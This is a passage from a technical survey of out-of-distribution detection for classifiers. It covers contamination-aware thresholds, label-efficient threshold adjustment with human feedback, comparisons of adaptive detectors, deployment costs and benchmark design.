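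The general proof uses the same reasoning. If CDC flags a share $f$ of the stream, its false-alarm rate can't exceed $f/(1-\pi)$, whatever the outliers look like. Since $f$ is at most $\alpha(1-\pi_{\text{up}})$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ as long as $\pi_{\text{up}}$ is at least the true contamination rate $\pi$.

### When the guarantee holds

The upper estimate can be too low if many outliers score above the old median, or if drift makes ID inputs look more typical than before. Let $d$ be the shortfall of ID inputs above the old median, compared with one half, and let $c$ be the share of outliers above it. Balachandran proves that the estimate is high enough, apart from a small chance of error, if

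$$(1-\pi)\,d \geq \pi c.$$

In the drift example, $d$ is 4 percentage points, so the condition would hold even if 76% of the outliers scored above the median. Checking this condition requires labels. An operator who doesn't want to rely on it can replace $\pi_{\text{up}}$ with a fixed limit, such as 10%, and the guarantee then holds whenever contamination stays below that limit.

A wrong contamination estimate does little harm when outliers are rare. With $\alpha$ at 10% and 5% contamination, CDC's false-alarm rate would be at most $\alpha/(1-\pi)$, or 10.5%, even if it estimated zero contamination. When outliers are common, CDC misses many of them, because it never flags more than a tenth of the window at this $\alpha$. If half the inputs were outliers and CDC estimated this correctly, it would flag at most 5% of the window and so catch at most a tenth of the outliers.

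The proof also requires the window to be a random sample of the inputs that the threshold will apply to. It doesn't cover a sudden change after the window closes, and it covers bursts only if the margins grow to allow for them. For a window of 4,000 inputs with bursts of up to 100, Balachandran's adjusted margin is about 0.4, which is larger than the whole 10% allowance, so CDC would flag nothing. Without bursts, CDC would also flag nothing if the window had 250 inputs.

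### How much detection CDC gives up

Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 runs that had at most 10% outliers and a false-alarm rate of at least 12% under the old threshold. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The average was almost the same, 4.1%, on the 840 bursty runs, although CDC used the ordinary margins for them.

The drawback was that CDC missed outliers. In the median run, it caught 67% as many as an ideal threshold, one set using known ID test inputs to give 10% false alarms. The figure was 78% for general-purpose image encoders and 59% for text. A repeat with new random seeds gave an overall median of 63%.

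Both thresholds use the same score, so this loss comes entirely from CDC's conservative threshold, which produced less than half of the allowed false alarms. Dropping the margin for chance from the contamination estimate raised the median to 71% and the average false-alarm rate only to 4.5%. Most of the conservatism therefore has other causes, probably counting drift as contamination and allowing for the possibility that every flagged input is ID.

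### Two worlds with the same stream

A detector without labels has to be somewhat cautious. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce identical unlabelled streams. In one version, a detector has a false-alarm limit of 10% and receives 10,000 inputs. Its old threshold flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs.

In the contaminated world, ID inputs haven't changed, but 500 of the 10,000 inputs are outliers. Their scores are distributed exactly like those of the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs, so 950 ID inputs and 500 outliers score below the old threshold, 1,450 in all. In the drifting world there are no outliers, but unusual ID inputs have become more common, so 1,450 ID inputs now score below the old threshold. The test scores and the stored training scores are the same in both worlds.

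A method without labels must therefore choose its threshold the same way in both worlds. In the drifting world, it may flag at most 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, since all of them are ID. In the contaminated world, 1,450 inputs fall below the old threshold, with outliers and ID inputs evenly mixed among them. If the method flags only the 1,000 lowest-scoring inputs there too, it catches about 345 of the 500 outliers, or 69%. Someone who knew that the ID inputs hadn't changed would keep the old threshold and catch all 500, with exactly 10% false alarms.

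For a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and a contamination rate $\pi$, the share of inputs below the old threshold is $\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)$, of which the method may flag $\alpha$. The most it can catch is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$, this ceiling is 92% at 1% contamination, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. A longer stream doesn't raise the ceiling, because the two worlds match exactly no matter how many inputs arrive. The limit therefore also applies to adaptive methods, unlike the learnability result of Fang and colleagues.

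The ceiling limits what a method can guarantee, but a method can exceed it on a particular stream. Real outliers often score well below most unusual ID inputs, which makes them easier to detect. CDC's median results were 81%, 75% and 54% at the three contamination rates, slightly above the ceiling at 5% and 10%. So although CDC's overall 67% is close to the 69% ceiling, this is not evidence that CDC is nearly optimal on these datasets, as Balachandran acknowledges.

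### Assuming that ID inputs stay the same

A method can avoid the ceiling by assuming that one of the two worlds doesn't occur. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume that ID inputs don't drift and that the operator knows the contamination rate, or at least an upper limit on it. They have a clean ID sample and an unlabelled mixed sample, and subtract one from the other. If $F_0(s)$ and $F_m(s)$ are the shares of the clean and mixed samples that score below $s$, the share of outliers below $s$ is

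$$F_{\text{out}}(s) = \frac{F_m(s) - (1-\pi)F_0(s)}{\pi}.$$

At the old threshold in the example, this gives $(0.145 - 0.95 \times 0.10)/0.05 = 1$, meaning that all outliers lie below the threshold, and the estimate is correct. In the drifting world, the calculation would give the same answer even though there are no outliers. A detector that relied on it would keep the old threshold and flag 14.5% of ID inputs.

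Dividing by $\pi$ also magnifies random errors when outliers are rare. For the detection rate to come within five percentage points of the target with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.3 million inputs in each sample at 5% contamination, and about 35 million at 1%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their method often missed more than the intended 5% of outliers when the samples were small and outliers were rare.

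### What a few labels can settle

A few labels can be enough to tell drift from contamination. In the two-world example, suppose someone checks ten randomly chosen inputs from below the old threshold. All ten are ID in the drifting world, but about a third of such inputs are outliers in the contaminated world, so the chance of drawing ten ID inputs there is only about 1.5%.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) similarly uses labels to clean the ID sample from which a detector sets its threshold. Suppose 1,000 reference inputs include 50 unnoticed outliers with the lowest scores, and the detector should flag 2% of ID inputs. Its threshold would be near the 20th-lowest score, so it would almost never raise a false alarm but would catch only about 40% of similar outliers.

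Deleting the 50 lowest-scoring inputs without checking them would fix this example, but in practice it would also remove some unusual ID inputs. The remaining sample would then look too typical, and the false-alarm rate would rise above its limit. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the lowest-scoring inputs (up to 50, for example) and delete only the true outliers. In their experiments, this caught more outliers while keeping false alarms under control.

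The method assumes that the ID inputs in the reference sample still match those in the stream. An operator could partly meet this condition by drawing the sample from recent inputs, but would have to label new samples as the stream changed.

### Checking accepted inputs at random

In some settings, people already examine every flagged input. A radiologist, for example, might review each brain scan that a model declines to classify. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use the resulting labels to keep adjusting the threshold. Their aim is to limit missed outliers, not false alarms. (They call the missed-outlier rate the "false positive rate".)

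The labels of flagged inputs say nothing about outliers that the detector accepted. People therefore also check a random share $p$ of accepted inputs, 20% in the experiments. With $p=0.2$, each outlier found this way stands for five, since about four others went unchecked. Let $w_u$ be 1 for an outlier found among flagged inputs and $1/p$ for one found in a random check. The estimated missed-outlier rate at a threshold $\lambda$ is then

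$$\hat M(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_u w_u\,\mathbf 1[S(x_u) > \lambda]}{\sum_u w_u},$$

where the sums run over all outliers found so far. Suppose people have found 95 outliers among flagged inputs and one in a random check. The estimated total is 100 outliers, of which the detector accepted five, so it missed 5%. If three of the flagged outliers score above a proposed lower threshold, the estimate for that threshold is 8%.

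The follow-up paper on ASAT, described below, uses this form. The 2024 formula instead divides by the number of outliers, and its proof works only if that number includes outliers nobody checked, so the operator can't know the number.

An estimate based on few outliers could be too low by chance, so Vishwakarma and colleagues add a margin:

$$\psi = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}\left[\log\log(0.75\,vN) + \log\frac1\delta\right]}, \qquad v = 1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{p^2}.$$

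Here $N$ is the number of outliers found, $\beta$ is the share of them found in random checks, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, set to 0.2. The double logarithm is needed because the system recalculates the threshold after every input, which creates many chances for error. The factor $v$ accounts for the extra uncertainty from random checks, where each outlier found counts as five. The system chooses the lowest threshold for which $\hat M(\lambda) + \psi$ is at most the limit on missed outliers.

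At first the margin alone exceeds the limit, so the system flags everything and people check every input. The next table shows how long this lasted in a simulation with a 5% limit. The last column gives the time until the actual missed-outlier rate was within one percentage point of the limit. This time varied widely between runs.

| Outliers in the stream | Inputs before any automatic acceptance | Inputs until close to the limit |
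|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

In every row, about 354 outliers come before the first automatic acceptance, so at 1% contamination people would have to check about 35,000 inputs first.

The constants in this margin come from coin-toss simulations and are unproven. The proven margin is much wider. With that margin and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the system would need roughly 17,000 outliers before it could accept anything.

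In the experiments with constant distributions, the system with the simulated margin missed fewer than 5% of outliers. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, missed far more. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite miss rates of 60% to 96% for such thresholds on OpenOOD.

### When the outliers change

The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently and that the kind of outlier never changes. If new outliers are harder to recognise, the old labels make the threshold look safer than it is. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The outliers were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, then images more similar to CIFAR-10, such as those in CIFAR-100. After the switch, the missed-outlier rate exceeded its limit until the system had collected enough of the new outliers.

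Using only the most recent outliers shortened this period but left the margin permanently wider, so people had to check more ID inputs. In a simulation where the system also restarted after detecting a change, a window of 10,000 outliers was a better compromise than one of 5,000. But if only 1% of the stream is outliers, collecting even 5,000 of them takes about 500,000 inputs.

### Updating the score as well

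A better threshold can't correct a score that ranks outliers badly, so *ASAT* ("adaptive scoring and thresholding"; Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labelled outliers to train a new score. It trains a small two-layer network on the classifier's features to separate these outliers from stored ID data. It trains a new version after every 100 new outliers at first, and less often later. It then sets the threshold with the method above and adopts the new score only if that score would accept clearly more ID inputs than the current one.

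With CIFAR-10 as ID data and similar images as outliers, ASAT accepted over 40% more ID inputs by the end than a system that started from the same energy score and adjusted only the threshold. Both kept the rate of missed outliers below 5%. But when the outliers changed from Places365 scenes to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT at first missed more of them than the threshold-only system, because its score had specialised in the scenes. It then recovered and again accepted more ID inputs.

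The proof for ASAT covers a more careful version of the method than the one tested. The proven version sets a score's threshold using only labels collected after that score was trained. The tested version also reuses the outliers the score was trained on, which could make the estimated missed-outlier rate too low. Yamada and colleagues found no such problem in their stationary tests, but they leave open why reusing the outliers works.

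They also measured the labelling cost in a simulation of 100,000 inputs, 20% of them outliers, with a 5% limit on missed outliers.

| Accepted inputs checked | Outliers missed | ID inputs flagged | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.96% | 13.25% | 36,235 |
| 10% | 4.24% | 12.57% | 39,257 |
| 20% | 4.23% | 12.59% | 46,229 |
| 40% | 4.25% | 12.53% | 59,535 |

Checking more accepted inputs barely changed either error rate. At the 5% level, about 30,000 of the labels are for inputs the detector flagged, which people would have examined anyway in the settings these methods are meant for. The random checks add only about 3,500. Under a stricter limit of at most 1% of outliers missed, people had to check the first 66,000 inputs, and by the end the system still flagged half of all ID inputs.

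Neither system limits false alarms. If ID inputs drift towards the outliers, the missed-outlier rate stays the same, but people receive more ID inputs to check. In a simulation by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the average ID score moved from 5.5 to 5, while outliers averaged −5 and both groups had a standard deviation of 4. At the threshold that misses 5% of outliers, this shift raises the false-alarm rate from about 16% to 20%. An operator could track this rate with the same labels, since flagged inputs and random checks together show what share of ID inputs the detector flags. But keeping both error rates low requires a score that separates ID inputs from outliers well enough, which changing the threshold cannot provide.

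## Adaptive and post-hoc detectors compared in deployment

An adaptive detector may separate ID inputs from outliers better than a fixed one, but it requires more from the system that runs it. The table compares two kinds of fixed detector with nine adaptive ones. Where sizes depend on the dataset, it uses ImageNet settings.

| Detector | Training data needed | Needs a batch | Test data kept | Gradient steps | What changes | First input |
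|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy | None | No | None | No | Nothing | Same score as at any later time |
| Nearest neighbour | All features | No | None | No | Nothing | Same score as at any later time |
| RTL, online | None | No | Two sums | No | Regression weights | Keeps its original score |
| POT | Class means | Yes | None | No | Virtual outliers | Waits for its batch |
| AUTO | One image per class, score statistics | No | Up to one image per class | Yes | Network weights | Scored by the original network |
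| STAMP | None | Yes | 64 images | Yes | Network weights | Waits for its batch |
| AdaODD | All features | No | Growing bank of features | No | Bank | Fixed nearest-neighbour score |
| OODD | Half the features, crops | No | Up to 2,048 features | No | Outlier dictionary | Compared with crops, not outliers |
| DynProto | Class means | Yes | 30 features per class | No | Outlier prototypes | Waits, then a base detector picks what to store |
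| TINS | 16 images per class | No | Up to 4,000 text features | Yes | Negative examples | Compared with dictionary words |
| DART | None | Yes, to start | Two averages per layer | No | Both averages | Waits, then softmax sorts its batch |

DART scores an input by its distances to the average feature of likely ID inputs and to that of likely outliers. It needs more than one input to form these two groups, so *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* tests it by starting with 20 inputs and then adding one at a time. With ImageNet as ID data, AUROC was 93.68% for iNaturalist but only 68.68% for Places, compared with 96.31% for Places in batches of 200. Ten of the 20 starting inputs were outliers. The detector received no labels, but an operator would need to know which inputs were outliers to assemble such a balanced sample.

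### When other researchers repeat the tests

Fan and colleagues reported large gains for RTL++ on CIFAR-10, but when Yang and colleagues tested it alongside OODD, RTL++ often did worse than the plain maximum logit. Each cell gives the missed-outlier rate, then AUROC.

| Test | Maximum logit | RTL++ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 61.32%, 87.52% | 54.03%, 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 41.68%, 91.10% | 64.30%, 87.06% |
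| CIFAR-100, near | 55.47%, 81.05% | 63.92%, 79.24% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 56.73%, 79.67% | 67.14%, 80.76% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 59.76%, 82.90% | 63.99%, 81.02% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 34.03%, 91.11% | 30.38%, 93.11% |
| ImageNet, near | 67.82%, 76.46% | 71.49%, 76.49% |
| ImageNet, far | 38.22%, 89.57% | 44.39%, 90.53% |

RTL++ missed more outliers in six of the eight tests, although its AUROC was higher in five. The far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 is the most surprising, and at least three differences between the experiments could explain it.

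- **Network.** Fan and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with 128 features, while Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which has 512. With the same number of inputs, a regression on four times as many features removes less of the error. Yang and colleagues also describe a batch size of 512 for all their experiments. If they fitted RTL++ to each batch separately, it could have reproduced nearly all the scores it was fitted to, including the wrong ones.
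- **Base score.** Yang and colleagues don't state which score RTL++ started from. In Fan and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, it helped softmax and energy but not ODIN.
- **Outliers.** Both groups used house numbers, textures and Places365. Fan and colleagues added three sets of cropped or resized scenes, and Yang and colleagues added handwritten digits. The share of outliers probably differed too.

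Yang and colleagues give only averages for RTL++, so readers can't directly compare results on the three shared datasets. The DART paper's re-test of plain RTL partly fills this gap. On CIFAR-100, with another Wide ResNet and outliers much like Fan and colleagues', RTL lowered softmax's missed-outlier rate from 80.37% to 64.11%. The rate fell from 70.36% to 40.20% with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, but only from 60.16% to 50.90% with Swin-T, another transformer. With Swin-T, the energy score alone missed 41.06%. The gain from RTL therefore depends heavily on the network, even on the same data.

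The same paper re-tested OODD. The table gives missed-outlier rates on clean images and on images with the 15 usual corruptions, applied to both ID inputs and outliers.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.37% | 44.64% | 89.19% | 71.57% |
| Energy | 79.95% | 38.25% | 87.85% | 68.91% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.48% | 84.79% | 87.17% | 95.58% |
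| RTL | 64.11% | 42.30% | 86.74% | 63.78% |
| OODD | 33.19% | 74.31% | 54.43% | 67.63% |
| DART | 33.12% | 15.95% | 52.73% | 19.16% |

OODD did very well on CIFAR-100 but missed far more outliers than softmax on clean ImageNet. A likely reason is that OODD builds on nearest-neighbour distance, which worked badly with the RegNet used for ImageNet in this test. An operator should therefore check how well the base score works on their own network before adding a dictionary to it.

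DART's results are impressive, but half of every batch consisted of outliers. Both papers also compare their own methods with competitors, so the competitors may have been tuned less carefully.

### What a lower miss rate is worth

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, 1% of them outliers, and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector raises 495 false alarms a day on the 9,900 ID inputs. If it misses 55% of outliers, it catches 45 of the 100. An adaptive detector that misses 25% catches 75, with no more false alarms if its false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If adaptation also raises that rate to 6.8%, the rate at which AdaODD rejected ID inputs after a stream of ImageNet outliers, false alarms rise to about 673 a day.

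| Detector | Outliers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| Adaptive, same false-alarm rate | 75 | 495 | 13% |
| Adaptive, more false alarms | 75 | 673 | 10% |

In the last row, catching 30 more outliers a day brings 178 more false alarms, and about seven in eight alarms are still false. Catching those outliers could matter a great deal, but it is worth the extra false alarms only if missing an outlier is at least six times as bad as reviewing a false alarm.

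The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% to still catch 75 outliers with half its alarms real. Papers that report only the missed-outlier rate at 95% ID acceptance don't show how a detector performs at that false-alarm rate. A drop in the missed-outlier rate from 55% to 25% may also be optimistic for this stream, since TINS and several other detectors lost much of their advantage when outliers were rare.

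### Running costs

Lu and colleagues mention detection delay, the consequences of errors, interpretability and computing requirements as practical criteria beyond the standard metrics. Delay matters most for a method that needs a batch. At 10,000 evenly spaced inputs a day, a batch of 200 takes 29 minutes to arrive and a batch of 512 takes 74. An operator could use a fixed detector to classify each input provisionally and revise the result later, if the application allows it.

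Gradient steps are the main computational burden. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so methods such as Tent roughly triple the computation per input. AUTO's measured slowdown was similar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that TINS needs extra time and memory, which may rule it out where either is scarce.

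Storing test features adds little computation. Comparing an ImageNet feature with OODD's full queue takes about 4 million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the 3.8 billion operations in a ResNet-50's forward pass. OODD's in-distribution (ID) dictionary is much larger. Built from half of ImageNet's training images, it holds about 640,000 features, takes up 5 gigabytes and requires 1.3 billion multiplications per input.

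Fixed detectors that use a feature bank also take extra time to run. *TriScore* (2026), which introduces a fixed detector without a bank, reports that its detector took 65.4 seconds to run the CIFAR-10 benchmark on one graphics processor, while nearest-neighbour search took 5.8 times as long. So an operator can't assume that a fixed detector is faster than an adaptive one.

#### Keeping users' data

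AUTO and STAMP store test images, while AdaODD, OODD and DynProto store features computed from them. A feature still comes from one person's input, so a hospital that had to delete a patient's data would need to know which stored images or features came from that patient. Entries in OODD's queue never expire, so the queue could keep an unusual patient's data for years.

RTL stores only sums, so removing one input's contribution requires its feature, which RTL has already discarded. DART keeps running averages that give older batches less weight. With the default setting, a batch's influence falls by a fifth with each new batch, to about 1% of its original level after 20. Updates to the model's weights are the hardest to undo.

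#### Reproducing a verdict

Anyone with the input, the model and the threshold can check a fixed detector's decision later. To check an adaptive detector's decision, they also need its state at the time. On ImageNet, a copy of OODD's queue takes about 17 megabytes. At 10,000 inputs a day, saving a copy after each batch of 512 would add roughly 330 megabytes daily. That is manageable, but the copies would preserve data that the operator might later have to delete. TINS shuffles its negative examples at random, so reproducing its scores also requires the random seed.

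The order of inputs can have little effect on a detector's average results. When Hu and colleagues presented four outlier datasets one after another to their CLIP-based detector, it missed 13.37% of outliers, compared with 12.79% in the standard test. But many individual verdicts can change even when the average does not, which matters to a person disputing a particular rejection.

#### Testing before release

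*SABRE* (2026), a method for choosing detectors under a budget, points to a recurring assumption that benchmark performance will hold in deployment. That assumption is doubtful even for a fixed detector when the inputs change. An adaptive detector also changes its decision rule, so a test before release covers only the detector states that the test streams produced.

Before relying on an adaptive detector, an operator can replay recorded inputs with known outliers inserted at different times, and run the detector beside the fixed one without acting on its output. The operator can also adapt the detector on a short sample, inspect what it has stored, freeze it, and then validate it like any fixed detector. Freezing after a short adaptation worked well for TTL, although the stream in that test contained one kind of outlier at a time.

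### Rules for when to adapt

An operator might avoid some of these drawbacks by adapting only when it is likely to help. Several 2026 papers propose or analyse ways to decide when to adapt, but they study classification among known classes rather than OOD detection.

In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined a method that adapts CLIP to each image separately. On datasets such as ImageNet, fewer than 10% of adaptations corrected a wrong answer, and some made a correct answer wrong. Their rule, CAS, compares CLIP's prediction for the image with its predictions for altered copies and skips adaptation when they agree closely. It could skip about 85% of adaptations without reducing accuracy.

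CAS separated useless or harmful adaptations from helpful ones with an AUROC of 91.10% on ImageNet. The energy score reached 57.27% and MCM 63.82%, so scores designed to detect outliers predicted poorly when adaptation would help. The CAS result may not carry over to detection, where an update can improve the ranking of inputs without changing any predicted class. The study also adapted the original model afresh for each image, whereas in a stream, skipping one update would affect later inputs.

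Kim and colleagues use the order of arrival. Their method, OATTA, learns how often one class follows another, which helps with wildlife cameras and activity sensors. In a shuffled stream such patterns are noise, so a gate decides how much to rely on them. Let $q$ be the model's own prediction and $p$ the prediction adjusted for order. The gate computes $L$, the average log ratio of how well two forecasts match recent predictions, one using order and one using only class frequencies. The final prediction is

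$$\hat p = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)q, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-m)/\tau}}.$$

The margin $m$ keeps the gate $\lambda$ low when the evidence from order, $L$, is weak, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the gate switches. With $m=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$, for example, $\lambda$ is 0.12 when order provides no evidence ($L=0$) and 0.88 when $L=0.2$. OATTA raised the unadapted models' accuracy by an average of 1.49 points across images, sensor data and text.

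OATTA learns class patterns from the model's raw predictions rather than its own adjusted ones, so its corrections can't reinforce themselves. WARDEN relies on the same principle. A version of OATTA for detection could learn that outliers tend to follow outliers, which would help when they arrive in bursts. But it might reject the first in-distribution inputs after a burst, and Kim and colleagues don't test this use.

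Another decision is when to undo adaptation. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a method that resets a classifier when a measure of collapse passes a threshold. In streams with 15 successive corruptions, it reset at most 5.2 times per run on average, so most changes of corruption didn't trigger a reset. Arrival order can also determine whether an adapted model needs a reset. On CIFAR-10, the method reset when images arrived in blocks by class but never when they were shuffled.

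Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse how long a model takes to recover after a change. Adaptation has little value if conditions change again before the model recovers. Similar neighbouring inputs slow recovery because they carry less information. In their bound, a batch of $B$ related inputs counts as

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + 4\sqrt{\varrho}/(1-\sqrt{\varrho})}$$

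independent ones, where $\varrho$ limits how slowly the dependence between batches fades. At $\varrho=0.25$, a batch of 200 counts as 40. The theory also assumes that reducing the unsupervised training loss roughly reduces the true error. Outliers can break this assumption, as Tent's results on mixed streams suggest.

### What a fair test must vary

The benchmarks behind most of the reported gains hold several important conditions fixed. A fair comparison should vary at least five:

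- **Contamination.** Streams should range from no outliers to half or more. With ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as outliers, DART's AUROC was 96.46% when half the inputs were outliers but 70.31% when a tenth were. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly raised the second figure to 96.21%, but an operator rarely has a balanced start.
- **Order.** Outliers should arrive at random, in bursts, and after a long run of ID inputs. Different kinds should also arrive in turn, as in OODD's drift test.
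- **Batch size.** Tests should include single inputs and report the first results separately from the average.
- **Outlier type.** Near outliers, far outliers and mixtures from several sources are all necessary, because a detector that learns one kind quickly may fail on another.
- **Drift.** ID inputs and outliers should change together and separately. DART handled equal corruption well, but its AUROC fell to 0.29% when ID images had the most severe corruption and outliers had the mildest. Its designers consider such a split unlikely when both come through the same sensor, but one dirty camera among several could produce something similar.

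These conditions can interact, so tests need to vary them together. The collapse experiment in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* is a partial model. It varied contamination and arrival order together and compared each adaptive detector with its own frozen version. A fair test should also include the best available fixed detector, because an adaptive method can improve a weak base score and still be a worse choice than that detector.

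The threshold should be set using data available before the test, as it would be in deployment. Averaging AUROC within batches, as DART's main tests do, can hide shifts in scores between batches. For example, if ID inputs score 0.9 and outliers 0.8 in one batch, and ID inputs score 0.6 and outliers 0.5 in another of equal size, AUROC is 100% in each batch but 75% over the two together. No fixed threshold separates ID inputs from outliers in both batches.
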